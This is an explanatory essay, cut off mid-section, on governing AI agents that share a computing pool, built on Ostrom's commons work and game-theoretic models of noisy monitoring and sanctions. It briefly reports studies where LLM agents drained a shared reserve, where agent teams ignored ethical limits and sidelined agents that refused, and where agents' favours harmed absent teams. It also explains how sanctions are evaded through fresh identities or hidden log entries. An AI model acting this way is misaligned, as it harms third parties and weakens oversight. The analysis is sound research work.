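# Institutional design for multi-agent AI systems under partial observability and unequal power

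## Shared resources, limited information and unequal power

An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out with little human direction. Many recent agents use a large language model to choose their actions. Companies and individuals now run agents alongside those of other owners, and the agents have to share resources such as computing time, access to a database or a budget of requests to a website. Institutional design for AI agents involves setting rules for this sharing and deciding how to check and enforce them. It borrows heavily from economics and political science, where researchers have studied for decades how people share pastures, fisheries and irrigation water.

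In a hypothetical case, four agents, A, B, C and D, each work for a different owner and draw on one pool of computing capacity. The pool starts with a reserve of 100 units and gains 40 more each hour, so each agent can take 10 units an hour indefinitely without shrinking the reserve. An agent that takes 15 units an hour gets more done for its owner. The agents draw in a fixed order, with D last, and each can see nothing of the others except the level of the pool when its turn comes. If the pool runs out, jobs stop halfway and the owners lose the work.

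If each of the four takes 15 units an hour, the pool loses 20 units an hour and the reserve is gone after five hours. In the sixth hour, A and B take 15 each, C gets the last 10, and D gets nothing.

### The pool as a commons

Economists would call this pool a common-pool resource, meaning that users are hard to exclude and one user's take leaves less for the others. In *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, the second chapter of *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom listed mainframe computers as an example alongside fishing grounds, groundwater basins and irrigation canals. She distinguished the stock (the basin, the computer) from the flow that users withdraw (the water, the processor time). A renewable stock lasts as long as average withdrawals stay within average replenishment. A weather forecast is also hard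 to keep from people, but it can't be overused because one person's use leaves no less for others.

It is often easier to exclude people from computing than from fishing, because whoever runs the machines can cancel a user's password, while keeping boats off a coast takes patrols. The pool is a commons for A, B, C and D because none of their owners can shut the others out, but a designer could change that.

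When A takes 15 units instead of 10, its owner gets all five extra units, while the loss to the reserve falls on all four. A is free-riding, which means it benefits from the others' restraint without showing any itself. The same arithmetic applies to B, C and D.

A would have little reason to hold back if the agents met for only one hour, but they meet every hour. A will need the pool again, and the others can respond to what A does now by drawing more themselves or by refusing to deal with it. By taking five extra units now, A may lose ten units an hour later. Whether that prospect restrains A depends partly on how much the later hours matter to A. Ostrom contrasts village fishers, who hope their grandchildren will fish the same water, with trawler crews, who can move along the coast once the fish are gone. An owner who can cheaply rent capacity elsewhere is in the same position as the trawler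 crews. Economists use the term "outside option" for what a party can get by leaving. The prospect of a response also restrains A only if the others can tell what A did.

"Take at most ten units an hour" is a rule. A log of every draw, together with a program that reads it, is a monitor: it gathers evidence about whether agents keep the rule but does nothing to them. A sanction is a penalty or loss of rights that follows a detected violation, such as halving A's allowance for a day because the log shows a draw of 15. An institution here means the rules in force among a set of agents together with the means of monitoring and enforcing them. Each part can fail separately. If there is no monitor, nobody learns of A's extra draws. A may also carry on despite everyone knowing, if there is no sanction, and a bad monitor can cause B to be penalized instead. Software also allows something that villages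 rarely had, a scheduler that refuses any request above ten units. This makes the breach impossible but gives somebody control of the scheduler.

### What the agents cannot see

Partial observability means that an agent or monitor sees only some of the relevant actions and states, or sees them with error. It takes three forms in the pool.

Suppose the reserve starts an hour at 100 units. The pool gains 40, and if A, B and C draw 10 each, D should find 110. D finds 105 and cannot tell from the level alone who took the missing five. If D punishes all three, it may well punish two agents that kept the rule.

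Perhaps nobody broke the rule. If a machine failed and the pool gained only 35 units, D would read the same 105. The state of the resource is hidden here, so the reading raises a false alarm about an agent that complied. People face this problem too. Ostrom notes that fishers and herders learn the structure of their resource through long use, while users of a groundwater basin may have to pay geologists and engineers to find out what they are sharing.

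Agents may also be uncertain about what the others know. Suppose D obtains a log that names A. If A does not know the log exists, it has no reason to hold back. If D retaliates by drawing 20 units and B has not seen the log, B may take D for the offender. A log of draws by name would show who acted, and a meter on the inflow would show the state of the resource, but neither resolves uncertainty about what others know unless every agent can read it and knows that the others can. Some doubt would remain even then, since Ostrom observes that users who come to understand their resource well still cannot be sure what the other users will do.

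*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, treats gaps in information between agents as a risk factor in their own right. Private information can keep agents with the same goal from coordinating and push agents with different goals into conflict.

### Unequal power

The four agents have unequal power because D draws last. Unequal power means a lasting difference in what agents may take, when they move, what they know, whom they can punish, or whether they write the rules.

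The order of moves matters most when the resource is short. Farmers along an irrigation canal face this problem. In some systems, Ostrom writes, a farmer near the head of the canal could use much less water with little loss of yield, and the farmers downstream would gain substantially. In others, the excess water flows down to them anyway, so cutting back upstream achieves nothing. The size of the advantage therefore depends on the physical system as well as on position. D has a small compensation for its position, because it sees the effect of the other three draws before choosing its own.

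Agents can also have unequal limits on how much they take. If A's account allows 40 units an hour and the others' accounts allow 15, A can take the whole hourly inflow by itself, whatever its place in the queue. Information can be unequal too, for instance if B's owner runs the machines and reads the full log while the others see only the level. According to Ostrom, how evenly users are informed depends on what information costs and on the rules for passing it on. Power to punish is unequal if C can suspend the other agents' jobs and nobody can suspend C's.

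The power to write rules is the most far-reaching, because its holder can change the other four powers. Ostrom distinguished operational rules (ten units an hour) from collective-choice rules (how that number can be changed, and by whose vote) and constitutional rules (who decides on that procedure). Törnberg (2026) applies this distinction to AI agents in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* and argues that humans should keep authority over the system's overall purposes and constraints, while the agents settle everyday matters within them.

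These advantages may belong to different agents. C might have the power to suspend jobs and still draw last. Fixing one advantage can also leave the others unchanged. For example, shuffling the order of draws every hour would end D's disadvantage in the draw order, but A would still have a larger account.

### Why well-behaved agents can do badly together

Most work on AI safety concerns alignment, roughly, getting a single system to act as its developers and users intend. Each of the four agents could pass any test of alignment, since it does what its owner asked and deceives nobody. Their combined draws still exhaust the pool, though no single draw would. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the same point about assistants that act rationally for the people they serve in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design,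 Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues call shared computing capacity, codebases and databases "artificial commons". They want researchers to test models inside the institutions that will govern them.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) supports this with an experiment whose setup is very close to the pool. In each run, four copies of one language model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) managed four simulated households that shared an energy reserve. Each agent could see the reserve's level but not what the others put in or took out, and the agents could not communicate. They were told to keep their own household supplied and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone. Only the refill rate differed between conditions. Together the households needed 11 kilowatt-hours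 a round from the reserve. All three models kept it healthy when it could replace at least that much each round, but they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs when it could replace at most 9.17.

The households could have avoided this by switching off some demand or drawing less. The researchers calculated that a single planner would have kept the reserve going under the same conditions. Purely self-interested users would also have kept it going if they valued each round at 95 percent of the one before, but at 90 percent they would have drained it much as the models had. Self-interest alone therefore does not explain the collapse; the groups behaved as though they gave later rounds too little weight. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cannot tell whether the cause was short planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve refilled or a failure to coordinate. More reasoning helped Gemini a great deal but did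 not help the other two models. The study had no mixed groups, rules or sanctions, and it did not test any remedy.

Agents can also go wrong when they cooperate. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model on 12 business and software tasks. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher on business goals but lower on ethics, partly because agents working on a narrow piece of the task lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole. When some agents in a team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and continued without them. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents did each other favours that the permissions allowed, and some of those favours harmed teams that were not present.

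These two studies concern cooperation rather than rivalry over a scarce resource, so they support the general point more than the case of the pool. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also notes that no study it reviews established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Some of the bad joint results may therefore have begun as faults in the individual models.

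### Hardin, Ostrom and the question of who can change the rules

The standard account of such failures comes from "The Tragedy of the Commons", which the ecologist Garrett Hardin published in *Science* in 1968. Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. Each herder gains the full benefit of an extra animal but bears only a share of the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

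Later writers turned the story into a game, which Ostrom sets out in *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of her book. Two herders can each respect a limit or ignore it. If both respect it, each earns 10. If both ignore it, each earns nothing. If only one ignores it, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. Each herder earns one unit more by ignoring the limit, whatever the other does, so both end up with nothing when both could have had 10. Many readers concluded that the only remedies were for the state to take control of the resource or for private owners to divide it up.

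Ostrom accepted the logic of the game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, but objected to using it as a description of the world. The prisoners cannot change their situation because the district attorney has fixed it, but people who share a pasture can often talk, agree on limits, appoint a guard and fine offenders. Some communities have managed shared resources this way for long periods, with arrangements that resembled neither the state nor the market, and Ostrom drew eight design principles from such cases. Her book also examines failures, to identify what separates them from the successes.

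The debate interests AI researchers because it concerns who can change the rules, which for software agents is a design decision. Developers can leave four agents in the prisoners' position, unable to talk or make agreements, as the energy experiment did. They can also impose limits from outside or give the agents some means of governing themselves. Experience with human institutions may be a poor guide to how agents will respond, because those institutions rely on lasting identities, reputations and the expectation of returned favours. Törnberg points out that an owner can copy, replace or reconfigure an agent at will. A fine has little effect on an agent whose owner can retire it and start a new copy under another name. Törnberg therefore treats principles from the social sciences as hypotheses to test.

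### What each kind of evidence can show

Some tests are easier to run with AI agents than with people. Törnberg proposes running identical copies of one population under two sets of rules and comparing the results, which is impossible with a fishing village. Such a test covers only the models and conditions in it. Evidence about longer histories and real stakes has to come from other sources, each with its own limits.

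| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Game theory | Which behaviour is stable, given stated payoffs, information and patience | Whether real agents have those payoffs or reason that way |
| Field studies of human commons | Which arrangements lasted among people whose livelihood was at stake | Which feature caused the success, since many differ at once |
| Laboratory experiments with people | What changes when a researcher alters one rule and holds the rest fixed | Whether the effect survives larger stakes and longer relationships |
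| Simulations | What follows over many rounds from behaviour that a researcher programs or trains | Whether deployed agents behave like the simulated ones |
| Experiments with language-model agents | How particular models act under particular instructions and rules | How other models, or the same ones under other instructions, would act |
| Observation of automated agents in open systems | What happens with real owners, real money and real opponents | What caused it, and how many violations nobody noticed |
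| Design proposals | How rules, records and penalties could fit together in working software | Whether the agents would keep to them |

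## Theory of cooperation when violations are seen imperfectly

A rule is stable if no agent would gain by breaking it while the others keep it. Game theorists call this an equilibrium. Whether a rule such as "take at most ten units an hour" is stable depends on what an agent gains by breaking it and what it can expect to lose afterwards.

### Cooperation under perfect monitoring

Suppose the two herders from the overgrazing game meet every season, and each sees exactly what the other did. A herder who ignores the limit earns 11 that season instead of 10. If the other responds by never cooperating again, both earn nothing from then on, so the cheater gains 1 once and loses 10 in every later season.

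Later seasons count for less than the present one. The discount factor, written δ, is the value now of one unit received next season. A herder with δ = 0.9 values next season's 10 at 9, and the 10 of the season after that at 8.1. Added up without end, a loss of L in every later round is worth δL/(1 − δ) now. Cooperation is stable if the one-time gain g is no larger than that:

g ≤ δL / (1 − δ)

For the herders, g is 1 and L is 10. The condition therefore holds for any δ of at least 1/11, or about 0.09, so even very impatient herders would cooperate. If the gain and the loss were equal, δ would have to be at least one half. A chance that the relationship will end has the same effect as impatience, because the cheat may be gone before the punishment comes.

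Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Permanent overgrazing is also an equilibrium, because a herder who held back alone would lose 1 a season.

The threat is also crude when there are more than two users. In *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems*, part of a 1996 book for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the economists Jean-Marie Baland and Jean-Philippe Platteau ask why many users who kept the rule would wreck their own resource to punish one who broke it. The offender could propose that everyone forget the matter, and the others would have reason to agree. Fining only the offender avoids this problem, though the group may still hesitate to impose the fine if it fears that the offender will leave. Baland and Platteau think this fear matters less on a crowded commons, where the remaining users would welcome having fewer people,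 unless they need the offender's labour for maintenance or in other dealings.

Fines also have an upper limit, because an agent will pay only if paying and staying is worth at least as much to it as leaving. A better outside option lowers that limit, and a strong agent may be able to refuse even a fine below it.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose now that the monitor makes mistakes. In each round it raises an alarm about a violator with probability p and about a complying agent with probability q, and every alarm brings a sanction S. An agent that complies loses qS a round on average. An agent that cheats gains g and loses pS. Compliance is the better choice if

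(p − q)S ≥ g

With g = 10, p = 0.20 and q = 0.05, the sanction has to be at least 10/0.15, or about 67. An honest agent sets off a false alarm one round in twenty, so it loses about 3.3 a round on average, a third of what cheating would have gained it. Raising p to 0.50 cuts the minimum sanction to about 22 and the honest agent's average loss to about 1.1. If p equals q, an alarm carries no information, so no sanction of any size deters cheating.

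| Change to the monitor | p | q | Smallest effective sanction | Honest agent's average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.05 | 67 | 3.3 |
| Better detection | 0.50 | 0.05 | 22 | 1.1 |
| Twice as many inspections of the same quality | 0.40 | 0.10 | 33 | 3.3 |
| Fewer false alarms | 0.20 | 0.01 | 53 | 0.5 |

At the smallest effective sanction, the honest agent loses qg/(p − q), or g/(p/q − 1), so for a given g the loss depends only on the ratio of p to q. Doubling the number of inspections doubles both probabilities, which halves the necessary sanction but leaves the honest agent's loss unchanged. Honest agents gain only from better checkability, meaning inspections that distinguish violations from compliance more reliably. In the computing pool, D could improve checkability with a log of draws, but not by reading the level more often while the inflow stayed hidden.

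The choice of threshold depends on the same ratio. Suppose D raises an alarm whenever the reserve is slightly low, which gives p = 0.50 and q = 0.20. The smallest effective sanction is 33, and honest agents lose 6.7 a round. If D waits until the reserve is very low, p might fall to 0.20 and q to 0.02. The sanction must then rise to 56, but honest agents lose only 1.1 a round. The strict threshold is therefore better for honest agents even though it misses most violations, provided agents can bear a sanction of that size.

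A designer can also reserve the heavy penalty for repeated alarms. With the original p and q and independent errors, an agent that cheats in each of ten rounds has a 32 percent chance of setting off three or more alarms, compared with 1.2 percent for an honest agent. The cheater is therefore about 28 times as likely to reach three alarms, whereas it is only 4 times as likely to set off an alarm in a single round. Deterring ten rounds of cheating with this penalty alone would take a sanction of about 322, but honest agents would lose less than 0.4 a round on average. This is one argument for graduated sanctions under noise. An agent could exploit the scheme by cheating until its second alarm and then stopping, so the early alarms need some penalty too. The scheme also depends on agents keeping the same name from one alarm to the next.

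### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Sometimes the only available sanction is to suspend cooperation for everybody. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in a cartel, a group of firms that restrict output to keep the price high. The firms all see the market price but not each other's output, so they can't tell whether a low price comes from overproduction or weak demand.

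The firms in the model restrict output as long as the price stays above a trigger level. When the price falls below that level, they all return to their ordinary competitive output for a fixed number of periods and then start restricting again. In equilibrium no firm overproduces, so the firms know that every low price results from weak demand. They still go through with the price war, which an outsider might mistake for the collapse of the cartel, because a firm that expected the others to overlook a low price would start to overproduce.

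Suppose the herders see only the state of the grass, which is poor in 5 percent of seasons if both respect the limit and in 20 percent if one cheats. After a poor season, both overgraze for one season and then return to the limit. Cooperation now requires a δ of about 0.69, whereas with perfect monitoring the same punishment would require only 0.1. Even if neither cheats, they spend about one season in 21 punishing each other. If the punishment were permanent, bad luck alone would end cooperation after 20 seasons on average.

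### Signals that identify the offender

The price wars are wasteful because the price does not reveal which firm overproduced, so the punishment has to fall on all of them. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) works out when a group can avoid this waste. Folk theorems are results showing that, when patient players repeat a game, almost any outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold it down to can be an equilibrium. The paper proves a version for players who see only a noisy public signal.

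Their central condition is that deviations by any two players must produce different probabilities of public outcomes. *Folk theorems by FLM (1994)* (2005), a blog summary, separates this from a weaker condition, under which the signal only has to distinguish between each player's own actions. The reserve level in the pool can meet the weaker condition, because A's overdraw makes a low reading more likely, but it fails the stronger one, because an overdraw of five units by B lowers the reading as much as A's does.

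A noisy signal can meet the stronger condition. A log that often names the wrong agent would satisfy it, as long as A's name appears more often when A overdraws than when B does. The signal should also, in general, have at least as many possible public outcomes as the two players have actions in total. Two agents that can each draw 10 or 15 units therefore need four outcomes, so an alarm that is only on or off has too few.

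When the log identifies an agent, the group can avoid this waste by fining that agent and giving the money to the others instead of destroying value. Suppose that p = 0.20 and q = 0.05, as before, and that an agent named in an alarm pays 67, which the other three divide. Each honest agent still pays 3.3 a round on average, but it also receives 3.3 from false alarms about the others. False alarms therefore redistribute money without making the group poorer. The money an agent receives does not depend on its own conduct, so it does not weaken deterrence.

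Transfers create a motive to lie. Baland and Platteau warn that when users supply the evidence, one may falsely accuse a rival to claim the payment. The theorem also assumes that players discount the future very little, and it does not determine which of the many possible equilibria a group will reach.

### When each agent sees something different

Under public monitoring, all agents see the same signal, so they all know when a punishment phase should begin. Under private monitoring, each agent sees only its own signal.

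Suppose each of the four agents has a separate alarm with a 5 percent chance of going off falsely, and D's alarm goes off. If everyone complied, there is an 86 percent chance that none of the other three alarms went off. D also expects the others to comply, as the equilibrium prescribes, so it has good reason to think its own alarm is false. Punishing by drawing extra units could also make D look like the offender, so D would do better to ignore the alarm. But if every agent reasons this way, nobody punishes and A can cheat safely.

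Players can still cooperate if their private signals nearly always agree. Hörner and Olszewski (2006), in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?*, proved a folk theorem for this "almost-public" case. They first showed that, under conditions like those Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin used, players can reach the same payoffs with strategies that depend on only a limited stretch of the past. Limited memory helps because a disagreement about what happened eventually stops affecting what players do. With unlimited memory, a single mismatched signal could leave two players acting on different histories indefinitely.

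Agents could tell each other what they saw, but then each would need a reason to report truthfully. A log that all of them can read avoids this difficulty by turning private signals into a public one.

### Farmers who watch each other

So far, p and q have come from a monitor that always does its work. When the users do the monitoring themselves, they need an incentive to do it. Franz Weissing and Elinor Ostrom analysed this in a 1991 model of farmers who take turns drawing water from a canal. The review *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) describes the model's two roles as a turn-taker, who can take more water than the rules allow, and a turn-waiter, who can spend effort on watching.

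There is usually no stable outcome in which each farmer always does the same thing. If the turn-taker never steals, watching is wasted effort, but once nobody watches, the turn-taker steals and watching becomes worthwhile again. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) notes that games between an inspector and the party being inspected typically have a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides choose their actions at random with fixed probabilities.

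A simplified version shows where those probabilities come from. Stealing brings the turn-taker 10, a turn-waiter who watches catches a thief half the time, and a caught thief is fined 40. The turn-taker is indifferent between stealing and not stealing when the turn-waiter watches half the time, because the expected fine is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 40 = 10. Watching lowers the turn-waiter's payoff by 1, and catching a thief raises it by 10 through recovered water and standing. The turn-waiter is indifferent between watching and not watching when the turn-taker steals 20 percent of the time, because 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1, so stealing persists at that rate in equilibrium.

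Doubling the fine to 80 does not reduce theft. The turn-waiter now has to watch only a quarter of the time to keep the turn-taker indifferent, and the turn-taker still steals 20 percent of the time because the turn-waiter's costs and rewards have not changed. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* suggests that severe sanctions may weaken monitoring enough to restore the incentive to steal, but in this simple version theft stays the same. Halving the cost of watching reduces theft to 10 percent.

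The result depends on the monitor adjusting its effort to how much theft it expects. If a program had to inspect a fixed 60 percent of turns, a fine of 40 would deter all theft, and a higher fine would do the same with fewer inspections.

Larger groups also give each farmer less reason to watch. If four waiting farmers share the recovered water and one of them watches, a catch is worth only 2.5 to the watcher, and theft rises to 80 percent. With six farmers, watching is not worthwhile even when theft is certain. Rotation can offset this because the next farmer in line is already at the canal waiting for water, so watching takes almost no effort. A Philippine study that Weissing and Ostrom cited fits the pattern. By Baland and Platteau's account, 80 percent of irrigation systems under 50 hectares had no formal guards, compared with 30 percent of those over 100 hectares.

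Paying a monitor can break the cycle, depending on what the monitor is paid for. *Composing games into complex institutions* (2021) analyzed irrigation games in which the last of four farmers is also a paid monitor. With a pay rate of 0.2 and a punishment rate of 0.7, nobody could gain by acting differently when the monitor worked and all four farmers opened their gates only a crack. If the monitor shirked while the farmers flooded their fields, the monitor earned nothing but could have earned 3.05 by working.

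*Black Sheep or Scapegoats* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016) identifies a flaw in paying inspectors for each detection, which is that they need offences to detect. Suppose the offence rate is 1 − m when an inspector checks a share m of cases. Detections are then m(1 − m), which is highest when m is one half. Checking more than half of cases would mean more work for less pay, so half of the possible offences continue. No reward per detection, however large, removes this limit.

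In *Guards vs Vigilantes*, Breen and Tavoni compare paid guards with users who punish at their own expense. Their model has cooperators, over-users and enforcers, and types of behaviour that earn more than average become more common. A population of only over-users is stable under both arrangements. An outcome without over-users is easier to sustain with guards, because the tax that pays for them also reduces the profit from overuse. However, guards make possible a bad outcome that cannot last with volunteer enforcers, in which everyone except the guards overuses the resource and the tax continues to fund the guards. Breen and Tavoni assume that everyone pays the tax, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

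### A record-keeper in place of direct observation

Agents that seldom meet the same partner twice cannot rely on watching each other. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, based their model of this situation on the medieval Champagne fairs, where merchants from distant towns traded. It would be impractical for each merchant to keep track of how every other had behaved, so in the model a judge called the law merchant keeps the records for them.

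Before a deal, a trader can pay the judge to find out whether the other party has an unpaid judgment. If the other party then cheats, the trader can sue only if they made that inquiry. The judge can award damages but cannot collect them. A cheat who does not pay goes on record, and later partners who inquire will not deal honestly with that person.

Suppose an honest trade is worth 10 and an inquiry costs 1, so a trader in good standing earns 9 a round. At δ = 0.9, all future trade is worth 81, and the trader will pay any judgment up to that amount to keep a clean record, even without a sheriff to enforce it. Milgrom and colleagues list five costly acts that the arrangement has to make worthwhile: behaving honestly, punishing violators, finding out how others have behaved, giving evidence and paying judgments. Traders have a reason to inquire about others because those who skip the fee lose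 the right to sue. Damages have to exceed the cost of a lawsuit, or victims would not give evidence.

Traders in this system need to know only whether a stranger has an unpaid judgment, but they depend on the judge to decide cases correctly and keep an honest record.

Historians dispute that the fairs worked this way. In *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) found that public institutions enforced contracts there and that the fairs rose and declined with public authorities' policies. The proof that records alone can support trade still holds under the model's assumptions, but the Champagne fairs are poor evidence that records have done so.

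### Free new identities

A record is useful only if it stays with the agent. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when anyone can discard a bad record by registering under a new name. An agent will not accept a sanction larger than the cost of a new name. If the deterrence condition requires a sanction of 67 and a new name costs 5, the effective sanction is 5.

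In their model, a large population of players pairs off at random each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1, and mutual defection earns nothing. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. A fraction α of players leaves after each round, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but a player with a new name looks exactly like a genuine newcomer.

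With permanent names, a simple rule works: cooperate with everyone except players who broke the rule in the previous round. A player who cheats gains 1 and then loses 2 in the next round, which is enough to deter cheating if no more than half the players leave each round. Occasional mistakes do little damage, because only the player who made the mistake suffers.

This rule fails when players can freely change names, since a cheat can return as a newcomer and receive full cooperation. The players could instead agree to all defect forever once anyone defects. That would be an equilibrium if no one made errors, but one mistaken keystroke or one malicious player would end all cooperation.

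A sturdier arrangement imposes dues on newcomers, who cooperate with established players even though those players defect against them some of the time. A cheat who returns under a new name faces the dues again, so cheating brings no net gain. The average payoff per round is 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the fraction of players who leave each round, compared with 1 under full cooperation. If 10 percent leave each round, the average is about 0.95. When turnover is low, players lose on average about half of one round's cooperative payoff over their lifetimes.

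Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where mistakes occur and fewer than 30 percent of players leave each round, no equilibrium does appreciably better than one in which newcomers are distrusted. No convention can therefore remove this distrust when players can freely take new names. Letting newcomers start with low stakes and build up trust is less efficient than requiring dues, because low stakes destroy value while dues transfer it to established players.

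An entry fee would more directly discourage players from taking new names, but it works badly when players differ in wealth. In one of their examples, a rich player feels a fee only a hundredth as much as a poor player does, and players stay for ten rounds on average. The fee must be at least 100 to offset a rich player's gain of 1 from cheating. A poor player can expect to earn at most 10 from taking part, so a fee that high would keep poor players out.

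Friedman and Resnick preferred an intermediary that issues each person one permanent pseudonym for each community. Players defect against anyone who uses an ordinary name, so everyone has reason to use the permanent one, and cooperation returns to nearly its full level. Encryption can hide from the intermediary which pseudonym belongs to whom, although an intermediary that watches when new pseudonyms appear might still guess the match. The scheme must first verify each participant's identity, which for software agents would have to be the owner's.

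Fake identities can also hide unequal power. Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* that many common measures of inequality, including the Gini coefficient, can be manipulated this way. If one owner holds 40 units of capacity and three others hold 10 each, the first can register four accounts of 10, and the records will show seven equal users. Some measures resist this manipulation, but they give a less detailed picture of inequality.

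### Rationality and common knowledge

Most of these models make the strong assumption that each agent knows the payoffs and the probabilities of error and chooses whatever serves it best. They also assume that this is common knowledge, meaning that every agent knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The price wars in Green and Porter's cartel depend on this common knowledge, because each firm must be confident that the others will read a low price the same way and respond together. Friedman and Resnick assume that the whole history of play is common knowledge, which lets them isolate the effect of name changes. They point out, however, that eBay's users hesitated to leave bad reviews for fear of getting one back, so real records have gaps.

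In Breen and Tavoni's model, users copy whoever is doing well, which is plausible when people are unsure of the payoffs or of how others think. The outcome depends on the group's initial makeup. If it starts with too few enforcers, everyone can end up overusing the resource, even though a good outcome would have been stable under the same rules.

Players in a mixed equilibrium have no positive reason to keep to the rates it requires. In the irrigation game, the turn-taker must steal exactly 20 percent of the time, but at that point both farmers are indifferent between their options, so real farmers could drift away from the required rate without immediately being worse off.

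Language-model agents may depart from the assumptions in other ways. Given the results of the energy experiment, a designer cannot assume that agents will act patiently just because their instructions mention the future. Only audit experiments can establish whether the agents respond to p, q and S as the deterrence condition requires.

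## Theory of why a stronger party would accept limits

The deterrence condition gives the smallest sanction that makes compliance worthwhile, but a group may be unable to impose one that large. If exclusion is the worst penalty available, an agent can lose at most the value of staying minus the value of its outside option.

### The ceiling on sanctions

Suppose two agents both value their place in the computing pool at 100. The weak agent could get only 20 elsewhere, so it can lose 80. The strong agent could get 70 elsewhere, so it can lose only 30. As before, an agent gains 10 a round by cheating, p is 0.20 and q is 0.05, so deterring it requires a sanction of 67.

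A penalty of 67 deters the weak agent from cheating because it is less than the 80 the agent would lose by leaving. The strong agent would leave rather than accept a penalty above 30, so cheating raises its average penalty by at most 0.15 × 30 = 4.5 a round. Because it gains 10 a round by cheating, the same rule does not restrain the strong agent.

A better monitor can close this gap. Raising p to 0.50 cuts the required sanction to 22, which is below both ceilings. For an agent that can lose at most M, the condition becomes

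p − q ≥ g / M

The strong agent needs a difference of at least 10/30, or one third, between the two probabilities. Doubling the number of inspections would give a difference of only 0.30, which is slightly too small.

Better monitoring cannot always make up for a low ceiling. Even with a perfect monitor, the sanction must be at least as large as the gain from cheating, so monitoring could not restrain an agent that gains 10 by cheating and loses only 8 by leaving. Strong agents may also gain more from each violation. If a large account lets the strong agent gain 20 a round, the sanction must be 44 with the better monitor, but the ceiling is still 30. An agent that runs the machines may also be able to keep its own draws out of the log, which lowers p towards q for that agent alone.

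The calculation also treats the two ceilings as fixed, although false alarms make staying less attractive. At a sanction of 22, an honest agent loses about 1.1 a round, or about 10 over all later rounds if δ is 0.9. If the figure of 30 left out that loss, the true ceiling would be about 20, and the strong agent would leave rather than accept the sanction.

A group can also increase how much constraint a strong agent will accept by making membership more valuable to it or leaving less attractive. Weaker agents can do this themselves if they supply something the strong agent needs.

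### Upstream farmers who need downstream labour

Farmers at the head of an irrigation canal can take water before anyone else, but they often cannot maintain the canal without labour from farmers downstream. The downstream farmers will not work on a canal that brings them no water, which gives the upstream farmers a reason to leave some. Ostrom and Gardner (1993), in *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons*, argued that farmers in such unequal positions can still make and enforce their own rules.

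Suppose the upstream farmers alone can maintain the canal well enough to deliver 40 units of water, while the two groups together can get 100. The extra work is as much of a burden to the downstream farmers as losing 10 units. The gain from cooperation is therefore 100 − 40 − 10 = 50 units. If the groups split it equally, the upstream farmers get 65 units and the downstream farmers get 35, 10 of which make up for their work. The upstream farmers still get more than the downstream farmers, but they accept a limit on their share because they would get only 40 units alone.

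Now suppose a donor pays for permanent headworks, the structure that diverts the river into the canal, and the canal delivers 100 units without any downstream labour. This improves the canal but removes the downstream farmers' only bargaining power, which was their labour. The upstream farmers no longer gain anything from an agreement. They can take as much as they can use, and the downstream farmers get what is left.

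In *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital*, Ostrom used this reasoning to explain why some canals in Nepal with modern headworks performed worse than canals with dams of mud and wood. In her account, the builders had not worked out who held which water rights, and the government did not consistently collect water fees and spend them on the canal whose users had paid them. If a canal had depended on its own users' fees, the upstream farmers would have had a new reason to keep the downstream farmers supplied.

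A laboratory game in *Environmental variability and collective action* (Anderies, Janssen and colleagues, 2012) shows what happens to the incentives over time. Five players, A to E, sit along a canal with A at the head. Each receives 10 tokens a round and decides how many to spend on upkeep. The canal's condition falls by 25 points a round and each token restores one point, so no player can maintain it alone. At 45 points or below, the canal delivers no water. If all five share the work and the water, each can earn 19 tokens a round. The researchers calculated that a cooperating group would earn 978 tokens over ten rounds, while a selfish group would earn 575 because upkeep would stop and the canal would fail after the third round.

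In one round, A can earn 30 tokens by spending nothing on upkeep and taking all the water it can use. If the others then stop contributing, the canal fails and A earns only 10 tokens in each later round. Compared with sharing, A gains 11 tokens once and loses 9 in every round after that. If the game continued indefinitely, sharing would be the better choice for any δ of at least 0.55. If an outsider maintained the canal for free, A would earn 25 a round by sharing and 30 by taking, and the others would have no way to respond, so A would take the water however patient it was.

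Upstream players may face only a loose limit on what they take, even when they need the downstream players. Janssen, Anderies and Cardenas (2011) found that upstream players took unequal shares and that downstream players revolted only when those shares became very large.

In the computing pool, D has no bargaining power of this kind because A needs nothing that D supplies. D would have some if the owners paid for the machines by subscription and capacity fell whenever an owner stopped paying.

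### Merchants who boycott a ruler together

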